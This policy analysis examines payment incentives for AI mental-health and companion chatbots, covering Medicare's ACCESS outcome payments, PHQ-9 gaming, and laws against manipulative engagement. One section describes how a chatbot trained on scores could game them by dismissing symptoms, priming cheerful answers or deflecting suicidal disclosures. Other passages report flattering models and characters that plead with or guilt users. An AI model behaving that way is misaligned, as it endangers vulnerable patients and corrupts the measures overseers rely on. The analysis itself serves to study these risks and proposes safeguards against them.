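A company that can measure patients repeatedly and submit the best result has several chances to record a good score. For example, a group of patients might have depression that doesn't change, but PHQ-9 scores that vary from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With one starting score and one final score, about 8 percent of them would show a fall of 5 points by luck. If the company gave the questionnaire every month from the seventh to the twelfth and submitted the best result, about 27 percent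 would.

Early reporting is still useful because someone who recovers by August and loses interest in the app may not answer a questionnaire the following January. Without early reporting, the company could lose credit for helping her, which would give it a reason to keep her using an app she no longer needs. CMS could keep this benefit and remove most of the luck by requiring two passing scores a month apart.

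Early reporting doesn't help with people who recover very quickly. A patient who feels well after two months, deletes the app and stops answering messages counts as a failure. The company also can't bill for months in which it provides no care. ACCESS therefore still rewards a kind of retention, but an occasional check-in satisfies the rules, and three hours of conversation a day earn the company nothing extra.

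### Which patients to take and when to refer them

A company paid for improvement earns more from people who are likely to improve. A woman who became depressed after her husband's recent death is more likely to improve than one who has been depressed for 20 years. CMS forbids companies to exclude a whole condition, but they can choose where to advertise and propose extra exclusions for CMS to approve.

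Because the targets depend on where each patient starts, companies have less reason to avoid the most severely depressed. Someone who starts with a score of 25 has plenty of room to fall by 5 points. The most profitable patient is probably someone with severe depression and little anxiety, who has to improve on only one questionnaire. CMS excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or moderate to severe dementia, so some of the people most in need can't join.

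Companies may also hesitate to send patients elsewhere. CMS reduces a company's payment if more than 10 percent of its patients start certain kinds of care for the same condition with another Medicare provider. For depression and anxiety, these include a psychiatric evaluation, which is often the first step towards seeing a psychiatrist or therapist.

In the example with 1,000 patients, the first 100 to start such care cost the company nothing. Each patient after that costs it $160, more than Medicare's full payment for the patient. If 200 patients start care elsewhere, the company loses $16,000. The reduction reaches its 25 percent cap at 325 patients.

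CMS applies only the larger of the two reductions, one for poor results and one for outside care. A company with 400 successes loses 20 percent for poor results, so up to 280 of its patients could start care elsewhere without a further loss. The companies with the best results therefore face the most pressure not to refer patients elsewhere.

The reduction makes sense because Medicare would otherwise pay twice for treating the same depression. CMS also requires companies to refer patients whose needs they cannot meet. But outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company that refers too few patients from one whose patients rarely need a referral. CMS could check how patients fare after they leave the program. If one company's former patients are unusually likely to end up in a hospital with severe depression, the company probably waited too long to refer them. Exempting psychiatric evaluations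 from the reduction when patients' scores have risen would also help, since companies should be referring those patients.

### How CMS tries to prevent gaming

People who quit or can't be reached count as failures, so a company can't raise its success rate by losing patients who are doing badly. The calculation excludes patients who move away or become ineligible. This is fair in most cases, but CMS should watch for companies that report an unusual number of patients as ineligible just before the year ends.

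Companies can't change the wording or order of the questionnaires or preselect an answer, and they have to record how and when they collected each score. CMS can audit these records, ask for device logs and take back money if a company can't support its figures. Audits are good at catching invented scores but much less likely to catch a company that sends the questionnaire right after a cheerful conversation.

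The overall question about whether patients feel better or worse could be useful even though the answer doesn't affect payment. If 70 percent of a company's patients met their targets but most of those patients said they felt no different, CMS would have reason to look more closely.

CMS also plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how difficult its patients are to treat. This could give companies a reason to help more than 50 percent of their patients, because patients and doctors may choose a company that helps 80 percent. Publishing the results also gives companies more reason to make their scores look good.

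The best safeguard is a control group. In the program's first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten people who try to join to a comparison group. They keep their usual care and must wait 12 months to enter the part of ACCESS they tried to join. Comparing the two groups can show whether ACCESS as a whole improves health or saves money. If CMS surveys both groups in the same way, natural recovery and regression to the mean can't distort the comparison.

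The control group doesn't affect what a company earns. If 35 percent of the control group meets the targets, a company where 50 percent of patients meet them still gets full payment for a 15-point improvement. CMS could use the control group to set the threshold, but a company with 1,000 patients would have only about 111 people in its control group, giving a margin of error of around 9 points. CMS would therefore need to combine the control groups of many companies.

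### England's recovery rate and Germany's new prices

England has much more experience with these questionnaires. NHS Talking Therapies, a free service for depression and anxiety, asks patients to fill them in at every session. Patients count as recovered if they start above the cut-off on at least one questionnaire and finish below the cut-offs on both. The service has long had a national target of a 50 percent recovery rate. Medicare uses the same figure, but recovery is a stricter test than a 5-point fall for patients who start with a high score.

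From April 2018, NHS England required local health bodies to tie part of the service's payment to results, including recovery, waiting times and patients' satisfaction. According to the NHS's annual figures, the recovery rate had risen from about 45 percent in 2014–15 to about 51 percent in 2017–18. It was 52 percent in the first year of the new payments and has since been close to 50. Most of the gain came before the payment rule, when services had a target and published their results, so publishing results may matter as much as paying for them. A few areas had tried outcome payments earlier, which makes the effects of publication and payment harder to separate.

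Some English therapists have described pressure to time the last questionnaire well or to end treatment as soon as a score drops below the cut-off. It is unclear how common this is. Recovery rates did not jump suddenly after April 2018, as they might have if gaming had started then. But services had already been under pressure to reach 50 percent for years, so any gaming could have begun much earlier.

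Another weakness of England's rate is that it leaves out anyone who attends only one treatment session. In 2022–23, about 1.2 million people started treatment and about 670,000 counted as finishing it, although some of the others were still being treated when the year ended. Medicare's stricter rule includes people who quit after one session. If 1,000 people start treatment, 400 quit after one session and 300 of the other 600 recover, the recovery rate is 50 percent by the English method and 30 percent by Medicare's.

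Since January 2026, Germany has required at least 20 percent of an app's negotiated price to depend on performance. At the average price of about €272 per activation, that would be roughly €54. The law's performance measurements cover how long and how often patients use the app, their satisfaction, and their own view of their health.

Payment for better health would give German makers a reason to care what happens after activation, which they mostly lacked before. Payment for frequent use would give makers of medical apps the same incentive as makers of companion apps. The effect will depend on what each maker and the insurers agree to count. Paying for completed exercises is reasonable for an app whose exercises only work if people do them. For chatbots, Germany would do better not to base payment on how often people use them.

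### A chatbot trained on PHQ-9 scores

If a company earns money when PHQ-9 scores fall, it may be tempted to train its chatbot to lower them. Some of what the chatbot learned would be good. It might learn to suggest a regular bedtime, a daily walk or a call to an old friend, because people who do these things often become less depressed.

But a chatbot can also lower a score by changing how people answer. Suppose a man answers "more than half the days" to five of the nine questions and "not at all" to the rest, for a score of 10. If he later comes to describe equally frequent symptoms as "several days", his score falls to 5 and he meets the target, even though he feels no better.

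Consider a woman of 74 who says she slept badly on nine of the last 14 nights. The chatbot could answer in several ways:

| Reply | Possible effect on her sleep | Possible effect on her score |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests getting up at the same time every day | Improves over several weeks | Falls over several weeks |
| Tells her that everyone her age wakes at night | None | Falls at the next questionnaire |
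| Asks about her best nights just before the questionnaire | None | Falls the same day |

Training based only on the score doesn't distinguish between these replies, and the last two are quicker and more reliable. The same training might teach the chatbot to ask new patients about their worst days before the first questionnaire, since a higher starting score makes the target easier to reach.

The ninth question is the most worrying, because it asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. A patient who reports such thoughts raises her score and may need care elsewhere. A chatbot trained on scores would therefore be rewarded if she kept them to herself, and it could learn to change the subject whenever she came close to mentioning them. No company should include that question in a chatbot's reward, and a separate system should check for danger.

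The PHQ-9 also leaves out things that matter to people, such as loneliness or whether someone has given up seeing her grandchildren. Holmstrom and Milgrom would call these unmeasured tasks. Treating depression often helps with them, but a chatbot could also cheer her up every evening while replacing the people she used to see. CMS has an optional questionnaire about daily functioning, including getting along with other people, and hopes to add a payment target for functioning later.

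Training a chatbot directly on the scores would be difficult because an ACCESS patient may produce only four or five in a year, after thousands of messages, whereas Chai could label every reply by whether the user wrote back. A company would probably train a second model to predict the score from the conversation, as one of Limbic's checks already seems to do for symptom improvement. That model would rate "I'm doing much better, thanks" highly even from someone who only wanted to end the conversation, so the chatbot would learn to get people to write like recovering patients, whether or not they were recovering.

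A company can more safely use the scores to compare finished versions of a chatbot. If changes in PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, it needs about 400 patients on each version to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference, which is feasible for a company with 1,000 ACCESS patients. Clinicians who don't know which version each patient used should also interview a sample of them by phone. If the new version lowers PHQ-9 scores by 2 points more than the old one but the clinicians find no difference, it has probably changed how patients answer the questionnaire rather than how they feel, and the company shouldn't release it.

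## Laws and enforcement that touch the money

Suppose a companion app tells a 15-year-old girl that her character will be lonely unless she buys it a present. A regulator could object to the company's claims, if it advertised the app as safe for teenagers, or to its failure to check her age. It could also object to the message, as a way of keeping her attached, or to the sale. Existing rules fall roughly into these four groups:

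| What the rule acts on | Example | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | State lawsuits against OpenAI | It can't call a product safe if it knows otherwise |
| Age and safety | California's SB 243 | It has to remind minors to take breaks and have a plan for suicidal users |
| Design that prolongs use | Washington's HB 2225 | It has to try to stop its chatbot pleading with minors who want to leave |
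| Payment | Utah's HB 452 | It faces limits on advertising in mental health chatbots |

Most of these rules limit what a company can do to get people to pay, rather than how much it can charge. None of them bans subscriptions or credits.

In August 2026, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and listed 16 laws that governors had signed.

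### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots: Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's parent company. Among other things, it asked how they "monetize user engagement", approve characters, test for harm and share what users tell them. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* gives children's safety as the main reason. It also raises the concern that children will confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, and that companies may then sell what they learn.

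The FTC issued the orders under a power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they aren't accusations. But the answers could show whether companies use measures that predict revenue to choose between versions of a chatbot. This is the largest gap in the evidence about payment.

The choice of companies limits what the study can show. The list omits Replika and the top-earning companion apps in early 2026, PolyBuzz, Chai and Zeta. Character.AI is the only recipient whose main business is companionship.

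The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that data was arriving and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year". These studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said he had kept the list short because he didn't want to describe an industry that had already changed. Since the study began, Character.AI has ended open-ended chats for minors and, in October 2026, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy.

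Ferguson also said he wanted to understand the market before suing anyone, and would then rely on existing law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. The FTC used this kind of law in its health data cases against BetterHelp and Cerebral. Separately, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

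### What California left out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a company that knows a user is a minor to tell them they are talking to AI and to remind them at least every three hours during continuous use to take a break. The company must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide with users of any age.

An earlier version of SB 243 went much further, with two restrictions that are not in the enacted law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Chai had trained its reward model to predict whether users would write back, so this wording came very close to banning what that model was for. The same clause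 covered rewards at unpredictable intervals. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*, a news report from before the bill became law, gives special messages, memories and storylines as examples of such rewards.

There was a good argument for removing the clause on engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a better conversation and a stronger pull to keep talking can lead to the same number of messages. The clause might therefore have outlawed a chatbot that got more replies by remembering the name of a user's sister, as well as one that got them by begging the user to stay.

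The surviving rule on breaks calls for a reminder after three hours. It will rarely matter, because younger Character.AI users spent about 18 minutes on each visit and most would never see it.

The law's damages are larger. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The $1,000 minimum equals 100 months of a $9.99 subscription. If breaking the law earned a company an extra 50 cents a year from each minor, one successful claim a year for every 2,000 minors would cancel the gain. But the person suing has to show that the violation caused the harm, which is difficult when the violation is a missing reminder.

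New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and is similar. It requires reminders that the companion isn't human, for adults as well as minors, and a protocol for suicidal users. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law's definition of a companion refers to software that remembers users to "facilitate ongoing engagement", but the law doesn't restrict engagement. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) treats the New York and California laws as a first generation, focused on disclosure and basic safety.

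In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. On September 10, 2026, he signed a less strict bill, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after getting tips from ChatGPT. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that companies must assess risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit. Auditors may see how a company chooses between versions of its chatbot, but the public won't, because the audit reports are confidential.

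A time limit costs some companies much more than others. An app that sells credits or ads loses revenue when a teenager has to stop, while an app that charges a flat fee or earns nothing from the teenager saves on computing. OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying that it combines strong protections with access to useful tools. The limits probably cost OpenAI little, since it has promised not to show ads to users it believes are under 18.

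### Washington's list of techniques

The most detailed rules on engagement are in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. Several of its examples match things companion apps have done:

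| What Washington restricts for minors | A practice it would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for companionship | Seewa's "I miss you" emails to people who had stopped writing |
| Simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave | A character that begs the user not to go |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership | Replika's romantic relationships |
| Asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | A character that sulks until the user buys it a dress |

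The list also covers excessive praise meant to prolong use and replies that isolate a minor from family or friends. The clause on purchases comes closest to regulating payment. A company can still sell the dress from a menu, but the character can't make the relationship depend on buying it.

The state doesn't need to prove a profit motive. Outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot's clingy goodbye came from a manager's decision, a reward model or romantic fiction in the training data, and the source makes no difference under this law. A company can keep training its chatbot to get more replies, but it has to look for the techniques that such training might produce.

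One gap in the law concerns the tactic that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, in which a chatbot tells a departing user it has "one more thing" to say. This isn't simulated distress. It might count as a statement "designed to discourage taking breaks", which the law also covers, but a company could argue that its character was only being chatty.

A larger gap is that the list protects a user only if the company knows she is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. A company that collects no data on age, like OpenCharacter, can more easily claim it didn't know a user was a minor. Adults, who provide most of the subscription revenue, get reminders that the chatbot isn't human but no protection from the listed techniques.

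Oregon passed a similar law in the same month, also effective on January 1, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another firm, Morgan Lewis, warns companion companies that complying with California's SB 243 won't be enough in Washington or Oregon, because SB 243 has no comparable ban on manipulative techniques (*Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

### Who may sell therapy

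An Illinois law from August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy in the state through AI alone. Licensed therapists can use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Nevada among the states with similar limits.

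Illinois's ban on AI therapy applies whether a subscriber, an employer or an insurer pays. Limbic's Unpacked, in which an AI voice leads therapy sessions under a clinician's supervision, would probably be illegal there if Limbic offered it outside a federal program. The law also gives companies another reason to call their chatbots wellness products. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash got a message urging them to email their legislators and complaining that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to do harm. ChatGPT was still available in Illinois.

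Utah's HB 452 limits ads within conversations and the sharing of chat logs for advertising, according to Gluck and Fryc. But the law covers mental health chatbots, most of which seem to earn their money from subscriptions or contracts. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which show ads and had the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes, would presumably fall outside it.

### China and the European Union

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. Unlike Washington's list, the rules covered adults as well as minors. They would bar companies from designing chatbots to replace social contact, control users' minds or cause dependence. Companies would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of talking and let them end the conversation easily.

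The draft also required separate consent before a company could train a model on users' conversations. That could affect the revenue model more than the ban on causing dependence, because no company is likely to write down that it wants dependent users. Chai's method needed records of when users stopped writing. If only a fifth of users agreed to share those records, a company could probably still train a reward model, but the data would come mainly from people who were comfortable sharing it.

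The EU's AI Act bans AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause such harm. A chatbot that talked a teenager into hurting herself might violate these bans. They would be much harder to apply to a companion app that made thousands of adults slightly lonelier, because the harm to each would be small and difficult to trace to the app. Mills reports that the Act's duty to tell people they are talking to AI is also now in effect.

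In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and a minimum age of 16 for using social media and AI companions without a parent's consent. It also asked the European Commission to address addictive design in a planned Digital Fairness Act.

### Fines, settlements and lawsuits

Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. According to Mills, the authority objected to weak age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data, and poor explanations of how Luka used it. These objections had little to do with how Replika made money. The fine equaled the revenue from about 80,000 yearly subscriptions at Replika's 2023 price. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model, which could matter more to the business because Luka had used people's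 feedback for training.

The lawsuits against Character.AI were more directly about design. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024, accused the company of engineering his dependence on its app. Character.AI argued that its characters' replies were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the replies as speech. Mills reports that the company settled five wrongful-death lawsuits in January 2026. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the company had built the app to keep teenagers attached or had only failed to protect them.

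The broadest accusation about money comes from eight states that filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, summarizes the alleged motive as a "reckless pursuit of profit". According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice while OpenAI misled people about the risks.

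The claim about agreeableness has some support. OpenAI released the overly flattering GPT-4o update after users in its A/B test liked it and, according to employees, were more likely to return the next day. This doesn't prove that the company set out to make the model flattering. The plaintiffs may not need to prove intent, because a company can break consumer protection law by misleading people, whatever its reasons.

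OpenAI answered that it has industry-leading protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had previously said it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for time spent. Internal records could show whether any of its teams had targets that conflicted with that statement.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta. At the rate of its best reported quarter, the ChatGPT app would bring in that much app store revenue in less than ten weeks. The states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, which could affect OpenAI's incentives for longer than a fine would. Florida had filed its own suit in June, and British Columbia sued in September.

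### The case against restricting engagement

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for rules but objects to borrowing them from social media. Ambrose advises against time limits, bans on targeted advertising, talk of "addiction" and scapegoating sycophancy. Ambrose prefers giving parents better controls, requiring companies to disclose paid content and funding more research.

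A good objection to time limits is that they apply equally to a girl who practices Spanish with a chatbot for two hours and one who spends two hours asking it whether her friends hate her. The trials of companion chatbots also provide little evidence for limits, because none randomly varied how long people could talk.

Parental controls would work better for those two girls, if their parents use them. But a parent who sets a one-hour limit doesn't learn what the character says when the hour is up. A ban on characters pleading with children protects those whose parents never open the settings, without taking anything away from the rest.

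Some critics object on free speech grounds even to rules about what a chatbot says. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller cites the Supreme Court's decisions in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full First Amendment protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's choices about what to present as protected editing. He is criticizing an FTC proposal on AI accuracy, but the argument also applies to Washington's list. A novelist can write a lover who begs the reader not to leave, and an app company could claim the same freedom for its characters.

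Vague wording strengthens this objection. A company can't easily tell when praise becomes "excessive", so it might make its chatbot cold to be safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related complaint about California's new social media law. According to Lecher, the group argued that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it effectively bans under-16s from social media.

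One counterargument is that the *Moody* majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how people behave online, without applying any standards of the platform's own. A chatbot message resembles such a feed more than a novelist's choice if a reward model picked it because the user was likely to answer. Companies would respond that they also train chatbots on their own rules about tone and safety, and most do.

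Some of Washington's clauses would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than others. The ban on tying purchases to the relationship should be the easiest to defend, since governments have long regulated how companies sell things to children. The ban on romance is more vulnerable because it restricts a subject of conversation. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues give some support to the clause on pleading. Such tactics tended to make people angry, though the experiments didn't test children.

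### Whether chatbots change

Washington's and Oregon's laws are not yet in force, so nobody can measure their effects. California's SB 243 requires annual reports from July 2027 on crisis referrals and suicide protocols, but these won't show whether chatbots have become less clingy. Ferguson told MLex that debates about these laws focus mostly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents.

In the best-documented change, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika within days of an Italian regulator's order in February 2023. De Freitas and colleagues measured how users' posts changed afterwards, but not how the chatbot's replies did. The same team also tested farewells, and Rauh and colleagues tested upgrade screens, but each study examined apps only once, so neither can show the effect of a law.

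Researchers could easily repeat the farewell test. They could set up accounts for fictional 15-year-olds in Washington and in a state without such a law, then say goodbye 1,000 times in each state before January 1 and again in the spring. If manipulative replies fell from 37 to 27 percent in Washington and didn't change in the other state, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Companies might change their apps nationwide to avoid running two versions. Both states would then improve, and the comparison would show no difference. Adding adult accounts would help, because Washington's restrictions on these techniques don't protect adults. The researchers should also count "one more thing" replies separately, because a company could comply by replacing the pleading with those.
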